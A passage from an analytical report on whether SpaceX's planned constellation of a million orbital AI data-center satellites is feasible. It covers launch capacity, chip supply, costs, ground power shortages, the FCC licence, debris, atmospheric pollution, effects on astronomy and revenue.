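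The shortage of launch sites makes the fast scenario nearly impossible on that schedule. Louisiana will not open before 2029, and the other three sites would allow at most 576 launches a year even if SpaceX got everything it has asked for. The slow scenario needs about 500 flights from Louisiana in 2031, or nearly 1,000 if Starbase can't reach the right orbit. That is one to three a day from a site one or two years old, which would be very fast but is conceivable. The four gigawatts don't depend on Forethought's 150-ton payload, because 100-ton flights would carry slightly more computing if the satellites weighed 25 kilograms per kilowatt.

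### Rockets, satellites and chips

Flying 14,300 times a year would take a fleet of only 39 ships if each flew daily, or 235 if each flew every six days. Replacing worn-out ships would be harder, because if each lasted 25 flights, SpaceX would have to build 570 a year, and as many boosters if they also lasted 25 flights. By comparison, Boeing builds about 480 airliners a year in its 737 family. If each ship lasted 100 flights, SpaceX would need to build only 143 a year.

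SpaceX has discussed building about 365 Starships a year. It is constructing two assembly plants called Gigabays, in Texas and Florida, due to be finished around the end of 2026. OKDIARIO's *SpaceX's Gigabay was shown up close* describes a factory built for 1,000 Starships a year. Actual output is far below both figures, but with modest reuse, rocket production would not be the tightest limit.

Each launch also burns about 4,500 tons of liquid oxygen and methane. The FAA says contractors will deliver these to 39A by truck until SpaceX builds a gas liquefaction plant. At about 20 tons per truck, each launch would need about 225 truckloads. Bain & Company lists propellant supply, factories and launch sites among the things SpaceX has to expand.

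Satellite production would need a larger increase. SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, or seven a day. To maintain a million AI satellites, it would have to build about 550 a day. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take 2,300 a day, with 500 square kilometres of solar panels and more than 90 square kilometres of radiators each year. SpaceX has talked about building thousands of satellites at its Bastrop factory, starting as soon as late 2027. Five thousand satellites would provide 0.6 gigawatts, the same capacity that 145 launches a year could lift if the satellites weighed 25 kilograms per kilowatt.

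Forethought expects that by the time Starship flies often enough, chip production will be a more likely bottleneck than launch capacity. To launch 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would need as many chips annually as the forecasts assign to all ground data centers built by 2030. Maintaining a million satellites would take 24 gigawatts' worth of chips a year. As long as SpaceX buys its chips from Nvidia, it competes for them with every ground data center.

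SpaceX plans to make its own chips at Terafab, a joint project with Tesla. The plant in Grimes County, Texas, would cover 100 million square feet (more than nine square kilometres) and bring the production chain under one roof, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*. Floor area is a poor guide to how many working chips the plant will produce, because making advanced chips requires specialised machines from a handful of suppliers and years of practice at reducing defects. TSMC, the most experienced manufacturer, broke ground on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. SpaceX has never run a leading-edge chip plant, so it seems safer to assume that satellites launched before 2030 will mostly carry chips bought from other manufacturers.

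### The capital, from a pilot to the full plan

A million AI1 satellites would cost $4.2 trillion in Forethought's middle case ($35 billion per gigawatt) and $5.8 trillion in its conservative case ($48 billion per gigawatt). Computing hardware makes up $3.1 trillion of either total. If launch prices fell to $100 per kilogram, launching the satellites would cost $300 billion, a small part of the total, assuming they weigh 25 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX would have to spend the full $4.2 trillion to $5.8 trillion again every five years.

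The table compares four fleet sizes, assuming that satellites weigh 25 kilograms per kilowatt and each flight carries 100 tons. The pilot fleet's cost includes a new Starship for every flight and satellites at $22 to $49 per watt.

| | Pilot | A few gigawatts | A million satellites | SpaceX's long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 12 MW | 4 GW | 120 GW, maintained | 100 GW added each year |
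| Satellites to build | 100 | 33,000 | 200,000 a year | 833,000 a year |
| Starship flights | 3 | 1,000 | 6,000 a year | 25,000 a year |
| Cost | About $1 billion | $140–190 billion | $0.8–1.2 trillion a year | $3.5–4.8 trillion a year |

SpaceX could launch the pilot without reusing any Starships and with only a small share of the flights already cleared, as long as one of the sites has a path to Sun-synchronous orbit. The company spent $3 billion on Starship in 2025, so it can afford the pilot. A launch in 2027 or 2028 therefore looks realistic.

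Launching four gigawatts of satellites would take nearly seven years at 145 launches a year, and by then the oldest satellites would be out of service. SpaceX needs a launch site in Louisiana, or a much higher launch limit in Florida, to finish sooner. It would also have to build three times as many satellites as the Starlinks it has made so far and buy about $100 billion of computing hardware. Reaching four gigawatts in the early 2030s seems possible if Starship reuse goes well and investors fund the project.

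To deploy a million satellites, SpaceX would have to run the Louisiana site at more than half its design rate, increase satellite production 80-fold, and spend around a trillion dollars a year. It seems unlikely to reach that scale before the late 2030s, even if launch becomes as cheap as it hopes. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost more than a tenth of current US GDP every year, mostly for chips.

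## Does orbit escape the limits on power and land?

Computing in orbit could be worth buying even at a higher cost if power on Earth isn't available in time. Chips make up most of the cost of a data center and lose value quickly, so a company with chips and nowhere to plug them in can lose more than it would by overpaying for electricity. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. SpaceX makes the same case for Starmind, calling its satellites "the fastest way to scale" as electricity gets harder to find on Earth.

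If that is right, a break-even launch cost of $100 per kilogram is too strict a test. A buyer in a hurry would accept a higher launch cost, as long as the shortage on the ground lasts until Starmind has satellites to offer and deploying them doesn't involve similar delays.

### How scarce power is

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025. Grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging already limit that growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects that some will never be built.

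In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, said its largest new data center customers might wait up to seven years for a connection. By late 2025 the Texas grid operator had requests to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new loads, over twice its record demand. The real demand is lower, because developers often apply in several places for one project and build only where they get power first.

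Data centers that generate their own power avoid the wait for a grid connection but may have to wait for gas turbines. GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, had about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations at the end of 2025 and planned to build around 20 gigawatts a year. A new customer for its large turbines could therefore wait about four years.

Local opposition is growing too. Lawmakers in New York, Georgia and other states introduced bills in early 2026 to halt new data centers for a year or more. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the opposition, counted $64 billion of US projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. But they had blocked only $18 billion of that outright, and a developer who loses a site can try again in another county or state.

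Orbit would help with only some of these shortages. A satellite needs no grid connection or gas turbine, but it needs the same memory and advanced chip packaging as a server on the ground.

### Land and sunlight

At Forethought's ratio, a one-gigawatt site running on sunlight alone would need 4.6 gigawatts of panels. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American solar farm fits 0.24 megawatts per acre if its panels track the Sun and 0.35 if they are fixed. The site would therefore cover 13,000 to 19,000 acres, or 53 to 78 square kilometres.

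That is a lot of land for one data center, and many counties would refuse to host it, but the amount is small for the United States. Matching the 120 gigawatts of a full Starmind constellation would take 1.6 to 2.3 million acres, while American farmers grow corn for ethanol on more than 30 million.

Orbital computing uses less land than solar-powered computing on the ground. If SpaceX's planned 125,000-acre spaceport in Louisiana could maintain the whole constellation, the constellation would need only about 1,000 acres per gigawatt. Solar panels covering the same land could power seven to ten gigawatts of computing, if the ground were dry enough to build on. A gas plant needs far less land than either, which is one reason developers in a hurry choose gas.

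Batteries are a tighter constraint than land. Forethought's all-solar design needs 80 gigawatt-hours of storage per gigawatt, more than American developers installed in all of 2025. Adding a gas turbine for bad weather removes most of that need.

Factories can expand, however, and panels are already plentiful. China installed 277 gigawatts of solar in 2024. With enough storage, that could run 60 gigawatts of data centers continuously, based on Forethought's ratio. The US installed about 50 gigawatts that year. Sunlight and land don't explain a gap that large. Permits, grid rules, tariffs and supply chains are more likely causes, and governments and companies can change all of them, though often slowly.

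Epoch AI similarly concluded that power is not a fundamental limit on AI in the US. Developers can add gas and solar, and they can pay well above the usual price for electricity because it is a small share of their costs. They can also make better use of the existing grid. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new load if the new users could forgo 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption. Most of the cuts would come during a few peaks in demand, when data centers could switch to batteries or generators.

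AI companies have already started to get power without relying on the grid. Williams, a pipeline company, is building gas plants in Ohio to power Meta's data centers directly, and the developer Crusoe has ordered 1.2 gigawatts of small turbines that Boom Supersonic adapted from its aircraft engine design. SpaceX did the same in Memphis with gas turbines, but in 2025 lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights group, gave notice that they would sue over the turbines' air pollution.

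McCalip expects high power prices to bring more supply, and expects some states to welcome projects that others turn away. That seems right for one gigawatt but less certain for a hundred, because opposition could spread and developers would all compete for the same equipment. Even then, the build-out would slow and prices would rise, but a physical limit would still be far off.

### What a year's delay is worth

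OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reported in 2025 at $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, implies a price for computing of roughly $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. In Epoch's model, running the data center accounts for about $0.9 billion of that.

Suppose a company has bought a gigawatt of chips and will replace them five years after purchase, regardless of use. If a delay leaves them idle for the first year, the company loses $12.4 billion. If it foresees the delay and orders the chips a year later, it avoids a full year of costs, which Epoch puts at $8.5 billion. It then loses only the profit, about $4.8 billion, and gets newer chips.

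The next table compares those losses with the extra cost of orbit. It assumes satellites that weigh 25 kilograms per kilowatt, 25% more satellites to make up for failed chips, and a saving of $12.5 billion per gigawatt on the ground. The last two columns show the delay at which orbit's extra cost equals the income or profit lost by waiting.

| Launch cost and satellite cost | Extra cost of orbit per gigawatt | Delay that justifies it, chips already bought | Delay that justifies it, chips not yet ordered |
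|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 per kg, $22 per watt | $62 billion | 5 years | 13 years |
| $200 per kg, $15 per watt | $12.5 billion | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| $200 per kg, $10 per watt | $6.3 billion | 6 months | 16 months |
| $100 per kg, $10 per watt | $3.1 billion | 3 months | 8 months |

Speed is a serious argument for orbit. If launch cost $200 per kilogram and satellites cost $10 per watt, an orbital data center would cost more than one on the ground but could still be the better choice for a company facing a two-year wait. At Falcon 9's launch costs, no plausible delay would justify building in orbit.

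But a company willing to pay $6.3 billion extra to avoid a delay could instead spend that money on power on the ground. Over five years, it would let the company pay about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for a gigawatt of electricity instead of 6. At that price, a developer can afford fuel cells, small engines, second-hand turbines or solar with a lot of storage, and several of these take only months to install. Comparing orbit with a seven-year wait for a grid connection, rather than with the fastest of these options, makes orbit look better than it is.

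If its chips have no power in Virginia, the company could also ship them by truck or aircraft to Texas or Norway. Export controls and customers' rules about where their data may be held restrict this, but few owners would leave $25 billion of hardware idle for a year if another site had spare capacity.

### When orbit could deliver

A developer who decides in December 2026 to build a 100-megawatt data center on a new site would have it by the end of 2028, based on the two-year benchmark SpaceX cites. SpaceX expects to start deploying satellites in 2028 at the earliest, and one gigawatt takes more than 8,000 of them. If they weigh 25 kilograms per kilowatt, launching that many would take well over a year and a half with every Starship flight approved so far devoted to the job, so the first gigawatt would arrive around 2030 even if everything went well.

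For now, putting data centers in orbit would be faster only than waiting in the worst grid queues. Forethought's slow scenario has about four gigawatts of data centers in orbit by 2031. Running continuously, they would use 35 terawatt-hours a year, or 7% of the increase in data centers' electricity use that the International Energy Agency projects by 2030. Starmind can't do much to relieve the power shortage that SpaceX uses to justify it, at least in this decade.

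The comparison could become more favorable to orbit in the 2030s. Once SpaceX has working factories and frequent launches, it could add computing without finding a new site each time, and each satellite could start earning revenue soon after reaching its orbit. A campus on the ground can also open in stages, but it needs a large share of its power equipment before the first stage opens. If ground projects were still backlogged, orbital capacity available within a few months would be valuable.

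Before the chips could run in orbit, they would have to go through assembly, testing and launch, and then wait while the satellite climbed to its final altitude. By the same arithmetic, each month of delay would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt.

### What the US licence allows

SpaceX also needs permission to use orbit. The FCC approved Starmind on 25 November 2026 in order DA 26-1273, giving SpaceX much of what it wanted. The licence covers six narrow altitude bands, called shells, between 500 and 1,002 kilometres.

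The order sets four deadlines, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The last column shows what they would mean if the satellites were the size of AI1.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 0.12 MW |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

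Accounts of the deadlines differ. Xinhua's *U.S. grants SpaceX to deploy 1 mln satellites* (2026) and Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) mention only the 2033 and 2040 deadlines. Smith's longer list of four dates is consistent with both, and GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) gives the same four.

SpaceX could meet the first deadline with one prototype. The second is much harder, because if SpaceX used all the time available for the first, it would have to go from one satellite to 100,000 in two years. In practice, it has to be building satellites in large numbers by the early 2030s. SpaceX also did not have to post a bond, which the FCC can keep if a company fails to deploy. Canales (2026) writes in *Starmind: licensed, not proven* that new rules exempt systems like Starmind, and expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used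 to work at Viasat, one of the companies that asked the FCC to reject the application.

The restriction most likely to matter is on debris. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for retired satellites only below 600 kilometres, which covers two of the six shells. The other four start at 686 kilometres or higher, and GeekRadar reports that SpaceX must file a final debris plan and have its licence modified before it can use them.

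In the layout that the Rubin Observatory study modelled, 998,240 of Starmind's million satellites would fly in those four shells. If the other 1,760 would fly in the two lower shells, they are the only ones for which SpaceX has an accepted debris plan. They would have about 0.2 gigawatts of computing power, enough for a large pilot. Approval for the rest is conditional for now, though SpaceX could ask to put more satellites at lower altitudes.

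The FCC licensed Starmind without an environmental review. Eight weeks earlier, it had voted to exempt satellite licenses from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). According to Smith, the FCC said in the Starmind order that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. It also declined to judge whether orbital data centers would be commercially viable, so the license is not evidence that they will be.

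SpaceX argued in its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), that the constellation would meet surging demand for AI computing. The FCC denied the petitions from Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's satellite business. Critics quoted by Common Dreams in *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) still object to pollution, debris and the lack of a review.

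Going to orbit doesn't avoid local opposition either. SpaceX needs the FAA's approval for each launch site, and launches are loud and force the closure of beaches, roads and airspace. The campaign group CSE, which objected to Starmind in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026), has also started to campaign against the Louisiana spaceport. Counties can turn away a data center for its noise and water use, and some may well object to 30 launches a day too.

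### Dead satellites and collisions

The FCC normally requires satellites in low orbits to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. Thin air slows a satellite even at these altitudes, and one with large panels comes down faster than a compact one. Its orbit shrinks at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = −*ρ* *C* (*A*/*m*) √(*μa*)

where *a* is the distance from the Earth's centre, *ρ* is the density of the air, *C* is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, *A*/*m* is the area facing the airflow divided by the mass, and *μ* is the Earth's gravitational constant. A dead, tumbling AI1 with 710 square metres of panels would present about half of that area on average. At a mass of two tons, and with average solar activity, that gives roughly the following.

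| Starting altitude | Altitude lost in the first year | Time to fall out of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 600 km | Reenters within the year | Less than a year |
| 700 km | 24 km | About 3 years |
| 800 km | 8 km | About 10 years |
| 1,000 km | 2 km | About 65 years |

AI1's size therefore helps SpaceX in the lower orbits. Even a satellite that failed in the lowest of the four upper shells would probably re-enter on its own soon enough to meet the five-year rule. One at 1,000 kilometres would stay in orbit for decades unless its thrusters still worked.

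SpaceX wants the option of moving some retired satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC has put off a decision. Even with a good plan, some satellites will fail before SpaceX can dispose of them. If SpaceX retired 200,000 satellites a year and lost control of 1% of them, it would add 2,000 derelicts a year, or 40,000 over twenty years. That is about as many objects as tracking networks now follow in all orbits, although drag would bring down many of the lower derelicts.

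Working satellites can manoeuvre to avoid collisions. SpaceX reported that Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, when the fleet numbered about 7,000. That is around 41 per satellite a year. At the same rate, a million satellites would make 41 million a year, or almost 80 a minute. The rate would probably be higher, because there is more old debris at 800 to 1,000 kilometres than where Starlink flies.

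The number of manoeuvres is less alarming than it sounds, because SpaceX moves its satellites at a much lower risk of collision than is common in the industry. Its threshold is about three in ten million, while a common one is one in 10,000. Starlink satellites also plan their manoeuvres automatically, but automation can't move a dead satellite, and it works less well if several companies share an orbit without exchanging their plans. Smith cites a list from the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, of nine companies planning orbital data centers. The dawn-dusk orbits with the most sunlight are limited, so they could become crowded, as good sites on the ground have.

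The risk from small debris is harder to assess, because satellites can't dodge what nobody can track. Starlink has logged 27,000 satellite-years without a confirmed debris failure, which implies with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 9,000 a year. At that rate, a million satellites would have about 110 failures a year. An AI1 has more than five times the panel area of a Starlink V3, so the same record can't rule out 550 or more failures a year. SpaceX could afford to replace that many satellites, but a collision that broke up even a few of them would create debris that endangers other operators' satellites.

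### Soot and metal in the upper atmosphere

A full constellation would retire 340,000 to 430,000 tons of satellites a year. SpaceX's disposal orbits would keep most of the metal out of the atmosphere, but by the earlier estimate, about a fifth of the retired satellites, or roughly 70,000 to 85,000 tons, would burn up. Natural meteoroids bring in only about 12,000 tons a year.

Satellites release tiny particles of aluminium oxide as they burn up. José Ferreira and colleagues at the University of Southern California estimated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of them. If AI1 satellites produced the same share of their mass, the fifth that burned up would add 8,000 to 10,000 tons of aluminium oxide a year. If the FCC refused the disposal orbits in order to reduce debris, and every satellite had to reenter, the total would rise fivefold to between 41,000 and 52,000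 tons.

In a 2025 modelling study, Christopher Maloney and colleagues found that 10,000 tons a year could warm parts of the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C and change winds around the poles. The particles may also speed up reactions that destroy ozone. Much of this is uncertain, including how large the particles are and how long they stay up. But the metal clearly does reach the stratosphere. Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled there contained metals from spacecraft.

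Rockets emit soot as they climb. The soot absorbs sunlight and can stay in the stratosphere for years because no rain falls there to wash it out. Maloney and colleagues estimated in 2022 that 10,000 tons of rocket soot a year could warm parts of the stratosphere by up to 2 °C and reduce ozone over the northern hemisphere.

Starship burns methane, which makes much less soot than the kerosene in Falcon 9, but 6,000 flights a year would burn about 27 million tons of propellant. If half of that burned above 15 kilometres, an average of 0.7 grams of soot per kilogram of propellant would release about 10,000 tons of soot at those altitudes each year. Studies commonly assume about 20 grams per kilogram for kerosene engines, so Starship would have to be nearly 30 times cleaner to stay below 10,000 tons. It may be that clean, but measurements of its exhaust at high altitude would be far better evidence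 than the choice of fuel.

These effects would not stop a pilot fleet, which would need only a handful of launches and retire a few hundred tons of satellites. The full constellation's effects look large enough that governments might intervene. No US agency has yet examined them for Starmind as a whole, because the FCC considers them outside its responsibility and the FAA reviews launch sites one by one.

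### The night sky

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the licence. It fears that big satellites in high orbits will stay bright longer than Starlinks do. It wants the FCC to protect optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency does.

A satellite at 850 kilometres is above the horizon for anyone within about 28 degrees of the point beneath it, measured around the Earth. If all million satellites kept close to the line between day and night, around 120,000 of them would be above the horizon at the end of evening twilight near an equinox. By comparison, someone with good eyesight under a very dark sky can see about 4,500 stars at once. Most of the satellites would be low in the west, and nearly all would set well before midnight at middle latitudes. In summer, and closer to the poles, many would stay in view all night.

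It is uncertain how bright AI1 satellites would look from the ground. Their solar panels have five times the area of a Starlink V3's, so with the same finish they would reflect five times as much light. But the panels have to face the Sun, so people on the night side of the Earth would mostly see their unlit backs. The radiators would be edge-on to the Sun and also reflect little. SpaceX has made Starlink satellites dimmer with darker materials and mirror-like films that reflect sunlight away from the ground, and could do the same for AI1. Astronomers' fears are reasonable, but AI1's brightness hasn't been measured yet. Observations of the first prototypes should settle much of the question.

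Even satellites too faint for the naked eye can spoil telescope images. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights, would be among the worst affected because each exposure covers a wide area. Twilight observations, which astronomers need to find asteroids approaching from the Sun's direction, would be disrupted most because they require looking low in the sky, where the satellites would be densest.

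SpaceX can use dark coatings to make its solar panels less reflective, but it can't stop its radiators from emitting infrared light that interferes with telescopes. A radiator at 67 °C emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 8.5 micrometres, within the range that ground-based telescopes use to study dust around young stars.

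## Who would buy the computing, and could SpaceX profit if the ground stays cheaper?

Some customers might pay more for computing in orbit than on the ground if their data is already in space or if other companies have taken every chip on the ground. SpaceX could also have its own reasons to build the data centers.

### Which work suits satellites

Turyshev sorts orbital computing into three classes. The first is processing data that satellites collect in space. A radar satellite, for example, could turn a huge raw image into a short list of ships and send down only the list. The second is computing inside a communications network such as Starlink. Its satellites already have lasers, pointing systems and ground stations, so revenue from the added computers has to cover only a share of what that equipment costs. The third is general computing for users on the ground, which competes directly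 with ground data centers. Starmind belongs mostly to the third class, though it resembles the second in sending its data through Starlink.

Data collected in space is the best fit for orbital computing, but there isn't much of it. The company Planet photographs nearly all the world's land every day, producing roughly 30 terabytes of images. Split among the 72 chips of one AI1 satellite, that is about five megabytes a second per chip, so a single satellite could probably analyse all of it. If demand grew a hundredfold, it would occupy about a hundred satellites.

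To compare jobs, Turyshev divides the data that crosses between space and the ground by the energy the computers use:

*Γ* = *D* / *E*

A one-megawatt cluster that is busy half the time and exchanges an average of 10 gigabits a second with the ground moves about nine gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. Processing data in orbit lowers *D* because the raw data stays there. General computing is harder because users and their files are on the ground, so every request and answer has to travel between the ground and orbit.

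A link's average speed is far below its peak. In demonstrations, lasers have sent data from orbit to the ground at 100 to 200 gigabits a second, but only while the satellite had a ground station in view under a clear sky. Suppose an AI1 has one 100-gigabit-a-second laser and a station in view 10% of the time, the sky is clear for 70% of that time, and overheads take a fifth of the remaining capacity. The satellite would average 5.6 gigabits a second, or 21 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. But if a million such satellites shared 1,000 ground terminals, only one in a hundred of the satellites in view could connect at any moment. The average per satellite would fall to 56 megabits a second, enough for a chatbot's text but little else.

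Starlink gives SpaceX a way around this, because clouds disturb its radio links to the ground much less. In its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) put the total downlink capacity of its 9,600 broadband satellites at about 800 terabits a second. A million AI1s, each producing a million tokens of text a second, would need 32 terabits, or 4% of that. If they instead sent nine gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, they would need 2,400 terabits, three times what Starlink has today. Starmind therefore suits chatbots and coding agents much better than work on video or large company databases. Musk expects Starlink's bandwidth to grow a hundredfold in about three years, according to *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (刘蕊, 2026). Even tenfold growth would ease the limit considerably.

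### Why inference fits better than training

Turyshev counts long training runs among the jobs that suit orbit, as long as the training data is already there. They do suit it by his measure, *Γ*, because little data has to be sent to the ground. But *Γ* leaves out traffic between satellites, and that traffic is the difficulty for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and all of them wait for the slowest connection.

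Each of the 72 chips in an Nvidia Vera Rubin rack has a 1.6-terabit-a-second connection to other racks, for a total of about 115 terabits a second. SpaceX rates the lasers on its Starlink satellites at up to 200 gigabits a second. An AI1 with four of them would have 0.8 terabits a second, less than 1% of what the same computer gets on the ground. Google plans to fly its Project Suncatcher satellites within a few hundred metres of one another, so that short laser links can carry far more data. Developers can also let groups of chips train separately and exchange results only every few hundred steps, which greatly reduces the traffic.

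SpaceX has had trouble with long links even on the ground. It ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, and then rented the site to the AI company Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX plans to build its next big training cluster on the ground, with 440,000 Rubin chips, and wants to open it in mid-2027.

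Inference needs much less coordination. The 72 chips of a Vera Rubin rack have about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough for a complete copy of a very large model, so each satellite can answer requests by itself. When SpaceX releases a new model, it has to upload the file only once, because satellites can then pass copies to each other by laser. Each copy of a two-terabyte model takes about 80 seconds to send.

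### What one AI1 could earn

Published prices for AI computing differ by a factor of three or more. OpenAI's 2025 contract with Oracle implies about $13.30 per watt a year. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, with about 1.6 gigawatts in operation, the business earns revenue of nearly $20 per watt a year, though this includes subscriptions and advertising, and SpaceX uses some of the computing itself.

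Musk guessed that Rubin chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt, probably per year, though he didn't give a period. SpaceX forecasts revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion once it has 10 gigawatts running, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). That is also $30 to $50 per watt. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said that new computing pays for itself in less than a year. A gigawatt costs at least $38 billion to build on Epoch's figures, so recovering the cost that quickly would take revenue of about $40 per watt.

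The table shows what one AI1 would earn in five years at each price if customers rented all 120 kilowatts the whole time and 9% of the remaining chips failed each year. The price per chip-hour is based on 1.9 kilowatts per chip, as in the B300 system that Nishball and colleagues priced.

| Starting price per watt a year | Same, per chip-hour | Five-year revenue if prices fall 20% a year | Five-year revenue if prices hold |
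|---|---|---|---|
| $13.30 | $2.90 | $4.0 million | $6.4 million |
| $20 | $4.35 | $6.0 million | $9.6 million |
| $40 | $8.70 | $12.0 million | $19.1 million |

The cost estimate uses assumed values of $34,000 per kilowatt for chips, 25 kilograms per kilowatt for the satellite's weight, $15,000 per kilowatt for building the satellite, and 12% for interest. It excludes communication links, insurance and operations.

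| One AI1 | Launch at $1,500 per kilogram | Launch at $200 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Satellite | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Launch | $4.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Interest over five years | $4.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | $14.4 million | $9.0 million |

At the price in Oracle's contract, the satellite loses money at either launch cost. At $20 per watt, it makes a small profit only if launch is cheap and rental prices hold for five years. At $40, it is profitable with cheap launch even if rental prices fall by a fifth every year, but with expensive launch it is profitable only if they hold steady.

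The estimated chip cost could be too low. If AI1 carries a full Vera Rubin rack, as Musk's description suggests, the chips would cost about $7.5 million, and the total with cheap launch would rise to almost $14 million. Revenue would also rise, because chips do more work per watt at low power, but it would have to rise by half to offset the extra cost.

The same 120 kilowatts on the ground would cost about $6.6 million over five years, with interest on the chips at 8%. An owner with a vacant ground site would make about $2.4 million more by putting the chips there, whatever customers pay to rent them. Orbit becomes worth using when the ground sites are full and customers still want more computing. In a shortage, the price can rise until it covers the costs of the most expensive supplier that buyers need, so SpaceX could make money in orbit while the ground stayed cheaper.

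Whether this happens depends on what is in short supply. In August Musk said it was memory. If so, every chip SpaceX launches is one it could have used on the ground, and Starmind adds nothing to the world's supply of computing. In October he instead named power and cooling, a shortage that orbital data centers could ease. But SpaceX is trying to install 20 gigawatts of power and cooling on the ground by the end of 2027, which is deliberately far more than it expects to need for its chips. If it succeeds, it will have cheaper places to put those chips when the first Starmind satellites fly.

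### What SpaceX gains from owning the rocket, the network and Grok

SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) presents the combination of rockets, satellite factories and xAI as an advantage. The most obvious gain is that SpaceX pays what a launch costs, not the price an outside customer would pay. In Google's calculation, the cost is $60 per kilogram and the price is roughly $250, so SpaceX would save about $570,000 on a three-ton AI1.

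Some of that saving disappears if SpaceX could have sold the flights to customers, but it probably couldn't have sold most of them. Musk told shareholders that SpaceX lifts about 2,500 tons a year and the rest of the world about 300, which would fill three Starships. Once Starship flies hundreds of times a year, launch cost is the right figure to use for Starmind.

For the next few years, though, AI satellites would compete with Starlink for room on Starship, and Starlink looks like the better cargo while flights are scarce. Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services brought in $5.25 billion in the third quarter, or about $2 million a year for each satellite. If each weighs as much as a V2 Mini, that is roughly $3.5 million a ton per year. A three-ton AI1 would earn between $0.5 million and $1.6 million a ton in its first year, and its chips would cost more than $4 million. Additional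 Starlink satellites will earn less than the current average, but the V3 has about ten times the capacity.

SpaceX won't soon run out of Starlink satellites to launch. Musk wants about 100,000 of the new ones. At two tons each, they would take 2,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tons apiece. In August he expected at least one flight a day within about a year, but by October he was forecasting one a week in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half. At two a week, launching those Starlinks would take 19 years. The argument that SpaceX needs Starmind to keep Starship busy makes sense only at several hundred flights a year. Even then, cargo that loses money is worth carrying only if it lowers the cost of the other flights by more than the loss.

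The laser network is a clearer advantage. On Turyshev's figures, it saves SpaceX about 600 kilograms of relay satellites for each AI1, and text would use so little of Starlink's capacity that sharing the network would cost almost nothing.

Finally, SpaceX could use the computing itself for Grok, without having to persuade an outside customer. It told shareholders in October that it uses about half of its computing and rents out the rest. Grok's developers can tolerate outages that an outside customer wouldn't accept, which is useful for testing the first satellites. But when one division of SpaceX pays another, no money comes into the company. If computing costs $9.0 million in orbit and $6.6 million on the ground, SpaceX is $2.4 million worse off using orbit, whichever division records the loss. Owning everything from the rockets to Grok gives SpaceX a strong position against Google or Starcloud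 in orbit, but it does much less to close the cost gap with the ground.

### What SpaceX has sold and spent

SpaceX has built a very large computing business since its listing, and the evidence for it comes from the ground.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $7.8 billion | $14.6 billion |
| AI revenue | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Capital spending | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |
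| Computing capacity reported | 1.4 gigawatts | 1.7 gigawatts |
| Order backlog reported | $47.5 billion | $63 billion |

Boucher (2026) reports in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that Johnsen expects capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. SpaceX plans to add 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027.

Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest computing customer. In May it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at Colossus and Colossus II. After several amendments, the agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity in December, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays $150 million a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). Google also rents computing from SpaceX, which told shareholders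 that the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter are for the two Colossus sites.

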